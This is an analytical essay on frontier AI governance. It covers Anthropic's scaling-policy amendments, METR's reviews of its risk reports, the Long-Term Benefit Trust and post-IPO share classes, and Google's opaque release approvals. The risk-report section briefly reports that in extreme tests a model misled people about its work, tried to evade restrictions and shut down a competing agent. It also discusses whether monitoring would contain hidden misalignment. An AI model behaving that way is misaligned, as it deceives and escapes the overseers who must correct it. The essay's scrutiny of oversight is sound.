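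In one sense the 2023 promise never bound Anthropic, because its board could always amend the policy. A published promise can still be useful, since breaking it is embarrassing and employees can quote it to their managers. Anthropic says its earlier policy was a "forcing function", meaning that the prospect of missing a deadline made teams finish safeguards they might have put off. Missing a goal has fewer consequences without the threat of a pause.

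Anthropic had also adjusted the policy to suit its circumstances long before 2026. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and failed to design some tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. It responded partly by tracking compliance better and partly by relaxing the rules, including extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The company reported these lapses itself and said they posed minimal risk, which is plausible for a three-day delay. In May 2025, eight days before it first activated the ASL-3 standard, it exempted itself from that standard's requirement to protect models against sophisticated insiders.

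Some amendments have weakened the policy, but one in April 2026 strengthened oversight by giving the LTBT the right to request outside reviews, a veto over the choice of reviewers and regular briefings. The trust has no veto over amendments, though, so the board could take these powers away after consulting it. The trust could respond by replacing directors, but that would be a drastic response to losing a right to briefings.

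Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of OpenAI's most persistent critics, also criticized Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. His nine complaints included the loss of the unilateral pause, the company's enormous computing deals, and a separate compliance framework that he said had no binding rules on internal use of models. Amodei replied at length in October, and Mowshowitz reproduces much of the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei conceded that Anthropic had handled some matters badly, but defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. He wrote that Anthropic's strategy is to show that a company can build the technology responsibly, and that this works much better if the company is at the front of the field.

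Amodei also pointed to Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos-class models. It first had them in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He estimated that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting. During the same months, it stopped promising to make such delays. If he is right about the loss, this is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes choose safety over revenue, though selected partners had access in the meantime, and delaying a release is much easier than stopping development.

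On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the pause. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all want Anthropic to stop. They share a complaint about the difference between its warnings and its conduct. Amodei's answer to Calvin addresses much of the same complaint: if the company must be at the front to influence others, it will have to build some of the things it warns about. That theory is hard to test and would justify almost any speed.

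### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report under the new policy on 14 August 2026, covering Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that it called Model 2. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In extreme test conditions, Mythos 5 had misled people about the quality of its work, tried to get round restrictions and shut down a competing agent.

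Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely. It adds that if a model turned out to be misaligned anyway, safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is less confident about hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does, which it rates only "somewhat likely" to be contained.

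METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the internal version of the report, which included passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They didn't have the wider access to company information that Anthropic has since promised to outside evaluators.

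Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes to wording and method after hearing its comments. Still, these terms gave the reviewers less freedom to publish than the RSP's terms, which let reviewers publish anything except confidential information. Anthropic wasn't obliged to offer the RSP's terms for this review, because a full outside review is compulsory only if the LTBT requests one, or if a significantly redacted report covers a model that Anthropic has judged able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

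The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

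Limited ability makes a model safe only temporarily, so the assessment of "low" risk could quickly go out of date. If a model can't carry out sabotage without people noticing, its developer doesn't need to know much about its goals. Each new model weakens that argument, and Anthropic would then have to rely on the alignment tests and monitoring that METR found less convincing.

Some of the withheld examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions therefore made the company look safer, whether or not it meant them to. Anthropic's policy required it to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, so many of them could have noticed the same problem. Anthropic doesn't have to publish internal feedback, and it isn't publicly known whether any of them objected.

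The review gives mixed evidence about Anthropic's internal process. The company's experts reached a conclusion that outsiders found reasonable, and they had raised their estimate of the risk without anyone forcing them to. But the chief executive and the officer approved a report whose evidence didn't justify the confidence they needed. METR (2026) had found a similar problem in the spring. It reviewed the February report's claim that the risk from automated research was very low and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

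Outside review seems to improve these documents. METR (2026) criticised the reasoning in an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Three weeks after publishing that report, Anthropic sent METR a revised version. METR reviewed it and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match. Anthropic would have little reason to keep inviting METR back if it only wanted approval.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

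The next disagreement was about the RSP's automated research threshold, which has consequences when crossed. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. If models normally become nine times better in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to become 81 times better that year.

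Anthropic amended this definition on 8 July, a week before the date on which the August report assessed its models, to clarify that the threshold requires actual acceleration. The threshold would not apply if AI tools only stopped progress from slowing, however much difference they made. The clarification is sensible because the threshold exists to catch runaway improvement, but its timing shows that a definition can change shortly before a judgement that depends on it.

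Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic concluded in August that its models hadn't crossed the threshold. It then gave METR much better access than the October reviewers had. Four researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Their best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

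METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't one of the investigators, went further, reading the evidence and the RSP to mean that Anthropic had already reached "dramatic acceleration". The range is wide enough that either side could be right.

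METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question. McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a real danger, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic from competitors and critics.

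METR's independence has limits too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's findings were unflattering, which is some reassurance. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge both the evaluators and the companies. She also thinks most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to verify.

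Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it concludes that one has, its promises to delay could apply, depending on its competitors, and a heavily redacted risk report on that model would need a full outside review. Neither the promises nor the review requirement applies if Anthropic concludes that the evidence is unclear, even if METR disagrees. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the RSP.

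## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its public share offering

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough to launch, and the board can overrule them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can choose most of that board, and its trustees own no shares in Anthropic. Their job has become harder since 19 November 2026, when the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the offering raised a record $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

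### What the trust is

In an ordinary company, only the shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that this pushes directors to put the shareholders' financial interests first. Becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) allowed Anthropic's directors to weigh the public's interests too, but only shareholders could hold them to this. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder" that could elect and remove directors but had no money at stake.

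The trust alone holds a special class of Anthropic stock, Class T, which can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Class T has no economic rights, so the trustees don't lose money if a delayed launch lowers the company's value, or profit if the value rises.

The LTBT is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Its trustees must pursue a purpose, whereas most trusts exist for particular beneficiaries, such as somebody's children. Their purpose, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They must also make sure that the company balances this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people it affects, so they can't simply choose the safest option every time.

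Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees may also request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse requests that would, for example, expose confidential customer information or cost far more than they would benefit the trust. These exceptions shouldn't keep the trustees from seeing a dangerous model's test results, but the trustees would have to know what to ask for. Anthropic must also give them advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. A merger would presumably qualify, but a model launch might not.

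Anthropic can sue to enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Delaware's statute permits this, and someone has to be able to sue trustees who break the rules. But the trustees may need to oppose the company and its shareholders. The public can't enforce the agreement, and Anthropic has announced no agreement like OpenAI's with California, which a state official can enforce.

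### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, became chair. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, but the lawyers' account doesn't describe a company veto.

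Only Shah remains from the original group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names three others:

- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer of 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security

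The fifth seat was empty in late October. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, Stubbs joined on October 21. Anthropic published its filing for the share offering five days later.

One former trustee now works for Anthropic. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reported that Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026, when Bahl and Robinson left. In August he left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His departure left the trust with three members, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee, but a trustee who might want a senior job at the company has a reason not to annoy its chief executive. A waiting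 period between the two roles would be an easy fix.

Weinberg and Pau also reported that the trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) says that they draw no salary from the company. Both could be true if the money is a fee or comes through the trust. Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested", which evidently means that they own no shares. They may still have a well-paid position to lose, though the pay is small next to what an Anthropic shareholder might make, and a trustee who once chaired the Federal Reserve could presumably find other work.

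### The directors they have chosen

At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Directors elected by the trust became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

Anthropic has credited the trust with choosing three directors: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent. The board had seven seats, so the trust needed a fourth director for a majority. R&D World pointed out that Anthropic hadn't said who the fourth was. The remaining directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president, Yasmin Razavi, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If the fourth director is one of the Amodeis, the trust's majority depends on one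 of the people it is supposed to oversee.

Kreps then announced on LinkedIn that he had left the board on 22 May. Unless the trustees have filled his seat, they have chosen only three of the six sitting directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes Class T directors as making up most of the board's authorised seats, so the trustees would still have the right to choose a majority. But while the seat is vacant, their three appointees could not outvote the other three directors, for example to delay a model.

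The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would need the directors they chose to do it, and could replace any who refused. This process is slower than OpenAI's in 2023, when the directors who distrusted Sam Altman could vote him out themselves. The extra step might prevent a rash decision, but it would also give the chief executive warning of a challenge.

### The founders' share

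On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. In it, the company divided its stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
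| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Class F is a single share held by a company called Founder LLC, and each founder still in that company has one vote on how to use it. With all seven present, any four can direct the majority of votes on ordinary shareholder matters, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The founders keep this power no matter how many of their own shares they sell or give away, and new stock can't dilute it.

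Class F expires only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If exactly three remained, two of them could apparently control 50.1% of the vote, even though they might own very little of the company by then, especially since each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

The founders needed a special share because they don't own much of Anthropic. Amodei has roughly 2%, according to Weinberg and Pau, and his co-founders have similar amounts, so ordinary voting would have left outside investors in charge. Anthropic called the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a draft of the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They left OpenAI together in 2020, and can more credibly claim to care about catastrophic risks than an index fund's managers can.

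Founder control protects Anthropic's safety work from investors who want faster growth, but not if the founders themselves want to go faster. In that case, the LTBT is the only body with formal power that is independent of both founders and investors. Class F shareholders can't elect or remove the directors chosen by the trust, so the founders can't use their 50.1% to take over the board directly, though they do choose the other directors.

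The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust was meant to make the board more independent of management, but the exemption gives a senior manager a larger role in choosing the board. The damage is limited because the trustees still elect their own directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that only independent directors sit on the audit and compensation committees.

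Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. This slows hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace every director at one annual meeting. Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't share its mission acquires the Class T share. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose.

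### Who can change or abolish the trust

Anthropic's lawyers wrote three ways to amend the trust's powers into its founding documents. The trustees and shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the board could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can also amend the powers without the trustees' consent, which the designers call a "failsafe".

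The designers included the failsafe because they were trying something new and reasonably wanted a way to repair it if the trustees turned out to be incompetent or hard to work with. They also made the required majority grow over time, because they expected mistakes to become more serious as AI advanced and Anthropic to have less need to experiment. But shareholders could also use the failsafe to remove the trust's powers when good trustees had just delayed a very profitable model. On paper, that vote would look the same as one held because trustees had behaved foolishly.

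Press reports put the threshold at 85% of shareholder voting power. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* says it was 75% before November 2025 and mentions an alternative route involving majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. The site's automated check rated that entry only partly supported, so it is weak evidence. However, a rise from 75% to 85% would fit the designers' plan.

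It is harder to tell how the 85% would be counted now that Anthropic has five classes of stock. If the weights for general matters applied, the founders would start with 50.1% and would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A vote. Outside investors couldn't reach 85% without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9%, so the founders could protect the trust from investors indefinitely. Investors with a little over 30% of the Class A votes could also protect it from the founders.

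Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the LTBT. If so, the trust is considerably weaker, changes to it are probably among the "limited matters" on which Class E votes, and the founders may not need outside investors' support to make them. In June, Fortune (2026) had reported on a Harvard paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but identified investors' ability to end the trust by a supermajority as a key difference. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees should now worry less about investors and more about the founders.

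Giving employees this vote would formalise what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff effectively decided who ran the company. Many people joined Anthropic because of its promises on safety, and they might refuse to help the founders abolish the trust. But many of them also own stock, and they might side with their chief executive in a dispute, as almost all of OpenAI's staff did.

### A dispute over a launch

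In a hypothetical case, Anthropic plans to launch a new model on 1 April. In early March, the trustees read the risk report and conclude that the model needs three more months of testing. All seven founders and nearly all the investors want to launch on time because a rival has just released a similar model.

The trustees would first give advice, which the chief executive could reject. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), they can veto a risk report only if it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, and a careful drafter would avoid the veto by leaving those comparisons out.

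On paper, the trustees could then prevail through the board. If they had appointed four directors and all four agreed with them, the board could vote 4–3 to delay the launch and could dismiss the chief executive if he launched anyway. Neither the founders nor the investors could remove those four directors through an ordinary shareholder vote.

If one of the four sided with the founders, the vote would be 4–3 for launching. The trustees could replace that director, but they couldn't tell the new one how to vote, because directors have to exercise their own judgement for the company. They would also have about three weeks to find a qualified person willing to join a public fight at a $1.5 trillion company. The trust doesn't seem to recruit quickly, since it has filled only three or four of its own five seats for most of 2026.

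An empty seat would be worse for the trustees. Suppose one of the trust's four seats is vacant, and its three directors vote for the delay while the other three vote against. A tied motion normally fails, so management's plan would go ahead even though the trustees have the right to a majority of the board.

If the trustees won the vote, the founders could try to use the failsafe. That would probably take weeks, since a listed company has to prepare documents and give its shareholders notice, and the founders might not get enough votes. If the trustees wanted a three-month delay, the founders might decide it was easier to wait. If the trustees wanted to stop a whole line of research, the founders would have much more reason to fight and plenty of time to organise.

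The trustees should therefore prevail in a short dispute if they have filled their seats and chosen directors who agree with them about the danger, but they are weaker in a long one. In either case, the staff could also threaten to leave, which no class of shares can prevent.

### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. Neither is a specialist in AI safety. Narasimhan still seems a good choice, because he is a physician who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines and vaccines, and is used to an industry in which companies can't sell a product until outsiders have examined the safety evidence. Liddell was a director of the American Technology Council, a White House body, and has worked on several presidential transitions.

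The Reuters report names the committee's members but doesn't describe what they may see or decide. The RSP gives no committee an explicit right to halt a release, so the safest assumption is that this one examines safety questions and makes recommendations. It could still be useful in that role, because two directors with time to read a risk report carefully will catch more problems than seven who skim it.

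The OpenAI committee is stronger on paper, because it can halt a release and its members must ignore shareholders' interests when they decide. Two of them, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, have also done technical research on AI safety. But the LTBT can replace Anthropic's directors more easily than anyone can replace OpenAI's committee over the OpenAI Foundation board's objections. A written right to advance notice of major launches and the power to postpone one until the full board meets would remove most of the difference.

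### What the trustees have done

The trustees' clearest achievement is their selection of directors for Anthropic's board. They could elect one director in 2023, and by April 2026 Anthropic said that directors chosen by the trust were a majority. The three directors whom Anthropic has publicly identified as the trustees' choices are all experienced executives from outside the company. The trustees have apparently never removed a director, so nobody knows how Anthropic would react if they tried.

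According to Weinberg and Pau's source, the trustees often attend board meetings and give their views on policy and safety. Since April 2026 they have also been able to request outside reviews of risk reports, but no such request has become public.

The trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit its first release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners, and the company did so. This is the most concrete safety decision they are known to have been involved in. It is weak evidence of their influence, though, because Dario Amodei defends the delay as an example of Anthropic's own caution and may already have wanted it. Evidence that managers had planned a wider release and changed their minds would be stronger.

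The trustees had a natural occasion to object in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its RSP and dropped its promise to pause. At the time, they could only advise on amendments and had not yet appointed a majority of directors. If any of them opposed the change, they did so privately. They have more power now, so their response the next time Anthropic weakens the policy will be more informative.

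### Whether the design is good enough

Anthropic's case for the trust rests on externalities, the good or bad effects a deal has on people who are not part of it. Someone who might die in a pandemic that an AI company's model helped to start can't bargain with the company the way its customers and suppliers can over price. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the larger these effects are, the less the public can rely on ordinary corporate governance, and that the law had not yet caught up with AI.

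Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on rare, extreme events, not day-to-day management, and to give its leaders a reason to test models carefully or protect them from foreign governments when launching first would be more profitable. It also called the trust an experiment that it wasn't ready to recommend to others. This modesty is to its credit, but now that the company is worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders have far more reason to end the experiment early than they had in 2023.

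An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic hadn't published the trust's details or shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. The S-1 answers part of this complaint, because Anthropic had to tell investors what each class of stock can do and had legal reasons to be accurate that don't apply to a blog post. But the trustees' rights are still untested against serious opposition, and the vote needed to abolish the trust should be simple enough to state in one sentence on the company's website.

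Mowshowitz objects to the trust's membership. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' backgrounds support him. They know about global health, foreign policy, central banking and physics, and the one founding trustee who had made his career in AI alignment is now at OpenAI. In 2023 Anthropic listed AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust would have.

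None of the trustees is an alignment researcher, but they have to recognise when a director has accepted a weak risk report. METR's criticisms of the August report were about the kind of evidence that a non-specialist might miss. The trustees choose directors and don't test models, and they can ask for outside reviews when they need specialists. Bernanke has made decisions in a crisis with incomplete information, and Stubbs can follow a technical argument. These are fair reasons to give three or four seats to people from other fields, but not all five. The trustees could appoint an alignment researcher to the empty fifth seat.

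TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. This was reassuring if they feared a sudden and unexplained dismissal, but less so if they wanted an overseer capable of removing a chief executive. Israel's answer is also less true now, because the trust could in principle assemble a board majority that would dismiss Amodei.

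The share offering makes such a conflict more expensive. A delay that once disappointed a few venture capital firms could now wipe tens of billions of dollars off Anthropic's market value in a morning, including part of the staff's savings. Anthropic warned investors in the filing that its public benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. It also said that the interests of the trust and the founders might differ from those of other shareholders, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported. Investors who read these warnings before buying will find it hard to claim that a safety delay surprised them.

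The public listing also helps outsiders a little, because many more shareholders now own enough stock to sue over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit. But a shareholder is at least as likely to sue over too much caution as over too little. The trustees are still the only people who can replace most of the board and have no shares of their own to protect.

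## Who decides at Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some power over safety decisions to people outside management. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI mostly leave these decisions to managers, and they don't always say which ones. Their boards can overrule management, as any board can, but the companies' safety frameworks give directors little or no role.

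The table lists who decides whether a company may release a model that has crossed a capability threshold. Google's entry comes from its April 2026 framework, and the others come from the 2025 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Board's role in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Google | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review new versions of the framework |
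| Microsoft | Senior executives whom the company designates | Little or none |
| Meta | A leadership team | Little or none |
| Amazon | Apparently senior leadership, which receives the test reports | Little or none |
| xAI | Unclear | Little or none |

### Google's AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. The original text listed four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose violates international law or human rights.

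On 4 February 2025, Google published a new version without this list. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says the update reflects the company's latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

A ban is easier to enforce from inside a company than a balancing test. An engineer who objected to a weapons contract could once cite the sentence in Google's 2018 AI Principles that ruled it out, but under the current version has to argue that the foreseeable risks outweigh the likely benefits, and a manager can disagree.

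The revision matters less for catastrophic risks. The 2018 principles already let Google go ahead with a risky technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and they didn't name anyone to make that judgment either. Google deals with extreme harms mainly through its separate Frontier Safety Framework.

### Three named councils, then none

On the same day that it dropped the list, Google published a version of the framework that did name some decision-makers. Google DeepMind (2025) set out dangerous levels of ability, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, and "alert thresholds" that would warn staff before a model reached one. When a model set off an alert, staff would write a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would have to approve. Google DeepMind gave three examples of such bodies:

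- its AGI Safety Council, which would also check from time to time how the company was carrying out the framework
- its Responsibility and Safety Council, whose co-chairs are the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the vice president for responsibility, Helen King, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*
- Google's Trust & Compliance Council, which Kent Walker, the chief legal officer of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, co-chairs, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026)

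These co-chairs are all executives, so the councils had little independence from management. But the Trust & Compliance Council sat outside the AI laboratory, and Walker's job includes managing legal risk but not building models. Google DeepMind also introduced the three councils with "such as" and joined their names with "and/or", so just one of them, or another body, could have approved a plan.

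The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dropped the governance section and left release decisions to "the appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 (2026) has a governance section again, but it is only one paragraph long. In it, Google writes that it has clearly defined who is responsible for assessing and mitigating risks, but doesn't say who that is.

In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of GovAI's team complains that readers still can't tell who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The writer likes most of the update, particularly its stronger security standard and its new, lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

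Because the names are missing, an employee who thinks a model is dangerous can't use the framework to find out whom to tell, and outsiders can't check whether the people who approve a launch are the same people who want it. Large companies reorganise their committees often, and Google may not want to revise a public policy each time, but it could list the current names on a web page and update them in a few minutes.

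### How a Gemini model gets approved

If a new Gemini model might help a small group with little money make a biological weapon, Google's 2026 framework requires staff to assess the model's abilities before its first release outside the company. For later versions, Google repeats the full assessment only if the model has meaningful new abilities and the company believes they could materially undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. Google's own staff decide whether an update meets these conditions.

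If the model sets off an alert, staff estimate how close it is to the dangerous level. They may conclude that it is still far off and raise the alert threshold. In 2025 a governance body had to approve the response plan at this point. The 2026 text doesn't mention approval here, so a team could apparently raise its own threshold without it.

If the model has reached the dangerous level, Google builds safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case, the same kind of argument OpenAI uses. The governance function then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may consider whether another company's public model has the same ability and weaker protection. Anthropic's board and trust must approve this argument if it plays a major role, but Google requires no extra approval.

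Google's governance function must also approve "high-risk internal deployments" of any model that can greatly speed up AI research or hide its actions well enough to evade basic oversight. Further development of the model doesn't need this approval. The function can waive the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers.

On paper, Google's governance function has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Google writes that external deployments take place "only after" the function has accepted the risk, whereas OpenAI's group just makes recommendations. But this power is a weaker check if the executives in charge of the launch hold it, because they would be approving their own work.

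The most likely decision-maker at Google is Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which Google doesn't mention in the framework. In its progress report, Google says the forum "approves model releases", but not who sits on it, how it votes or whether anyone can overrule it. Applications built on the models go through separate reviews.

There is no public case of the forum refusing or delaying a model. The best evidence that the process has some substance comes from the launch of Gemini 3. Google published a report explaining how it had tested the model against its thresholds and why it considered the launch safe, gave the UK AI Security Institute early access, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. This shows that the testing was done, but not that anyone at Google could have blocked the launch.

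Google also changed the leadership of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in 2026. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder, announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory and reports to Pichai. Hassabis handed over daily operations and became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

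Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, research and the Gemini app. If the Launch Review forum answers to him, he is responsible for approving the models as well as for building them and getting people to use them. Hassabis will have more time to think about the dangers of AGI, but his new role at the laboratory is advisory, so he may have less control over individual launches. Neither message explains who is responsible for launch safety. Pichai told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work".

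### What reaches Alphabet's board

Google DeepMind has no independent board with a published safety mandate, so overseeing its safety commitments falls to Alphabet's directors. Besides meetings of the full board, they have two formal ways to address those commitments.

The AGI Futures Council brings together some of Alphabet's directors and Google's senior managers. According to Google, it gives the board and management recommendations on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety. It doesn't approve models. It could still be useful, since directors who discuss AGI with managers several times a year will ask better questions than directors who see one slide about it. (Google hasn't said how often the council meets.)

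Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee, created in October 2025, may investigate any matter it considers necessary, "with full access to all Alphabet books, records, facilities, and employees". Like Alphabet's other committees, it can hire outside advisers without asking management. Its members could therefore ask for the raw test results for the next Gemini model and pay an expert to explain them, and nobody at Google could properly refuse.

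Nothing obliges the committee to examine AI risks. Its stated subjects are legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, which Alphabet says include risks related to AI "as needed". Google hasn't promised to tell the committee when a model reaches a dangerous level, and the committee has no explicit right to halt a release. It met once in 2025. Its three members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, are already busy because they also make up the whole Audit Committee, which met thirteen times that year.

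In 2026, the Shareholder Association for Research & Education, acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, asked Alphabet to clarify its board's role by writing AI oversight into the Audit Committee's charter. The association was mainly concerned with human rights. It complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' charters in October 2025, and that this left nobody clearly accountable for AI's effects on those rights.

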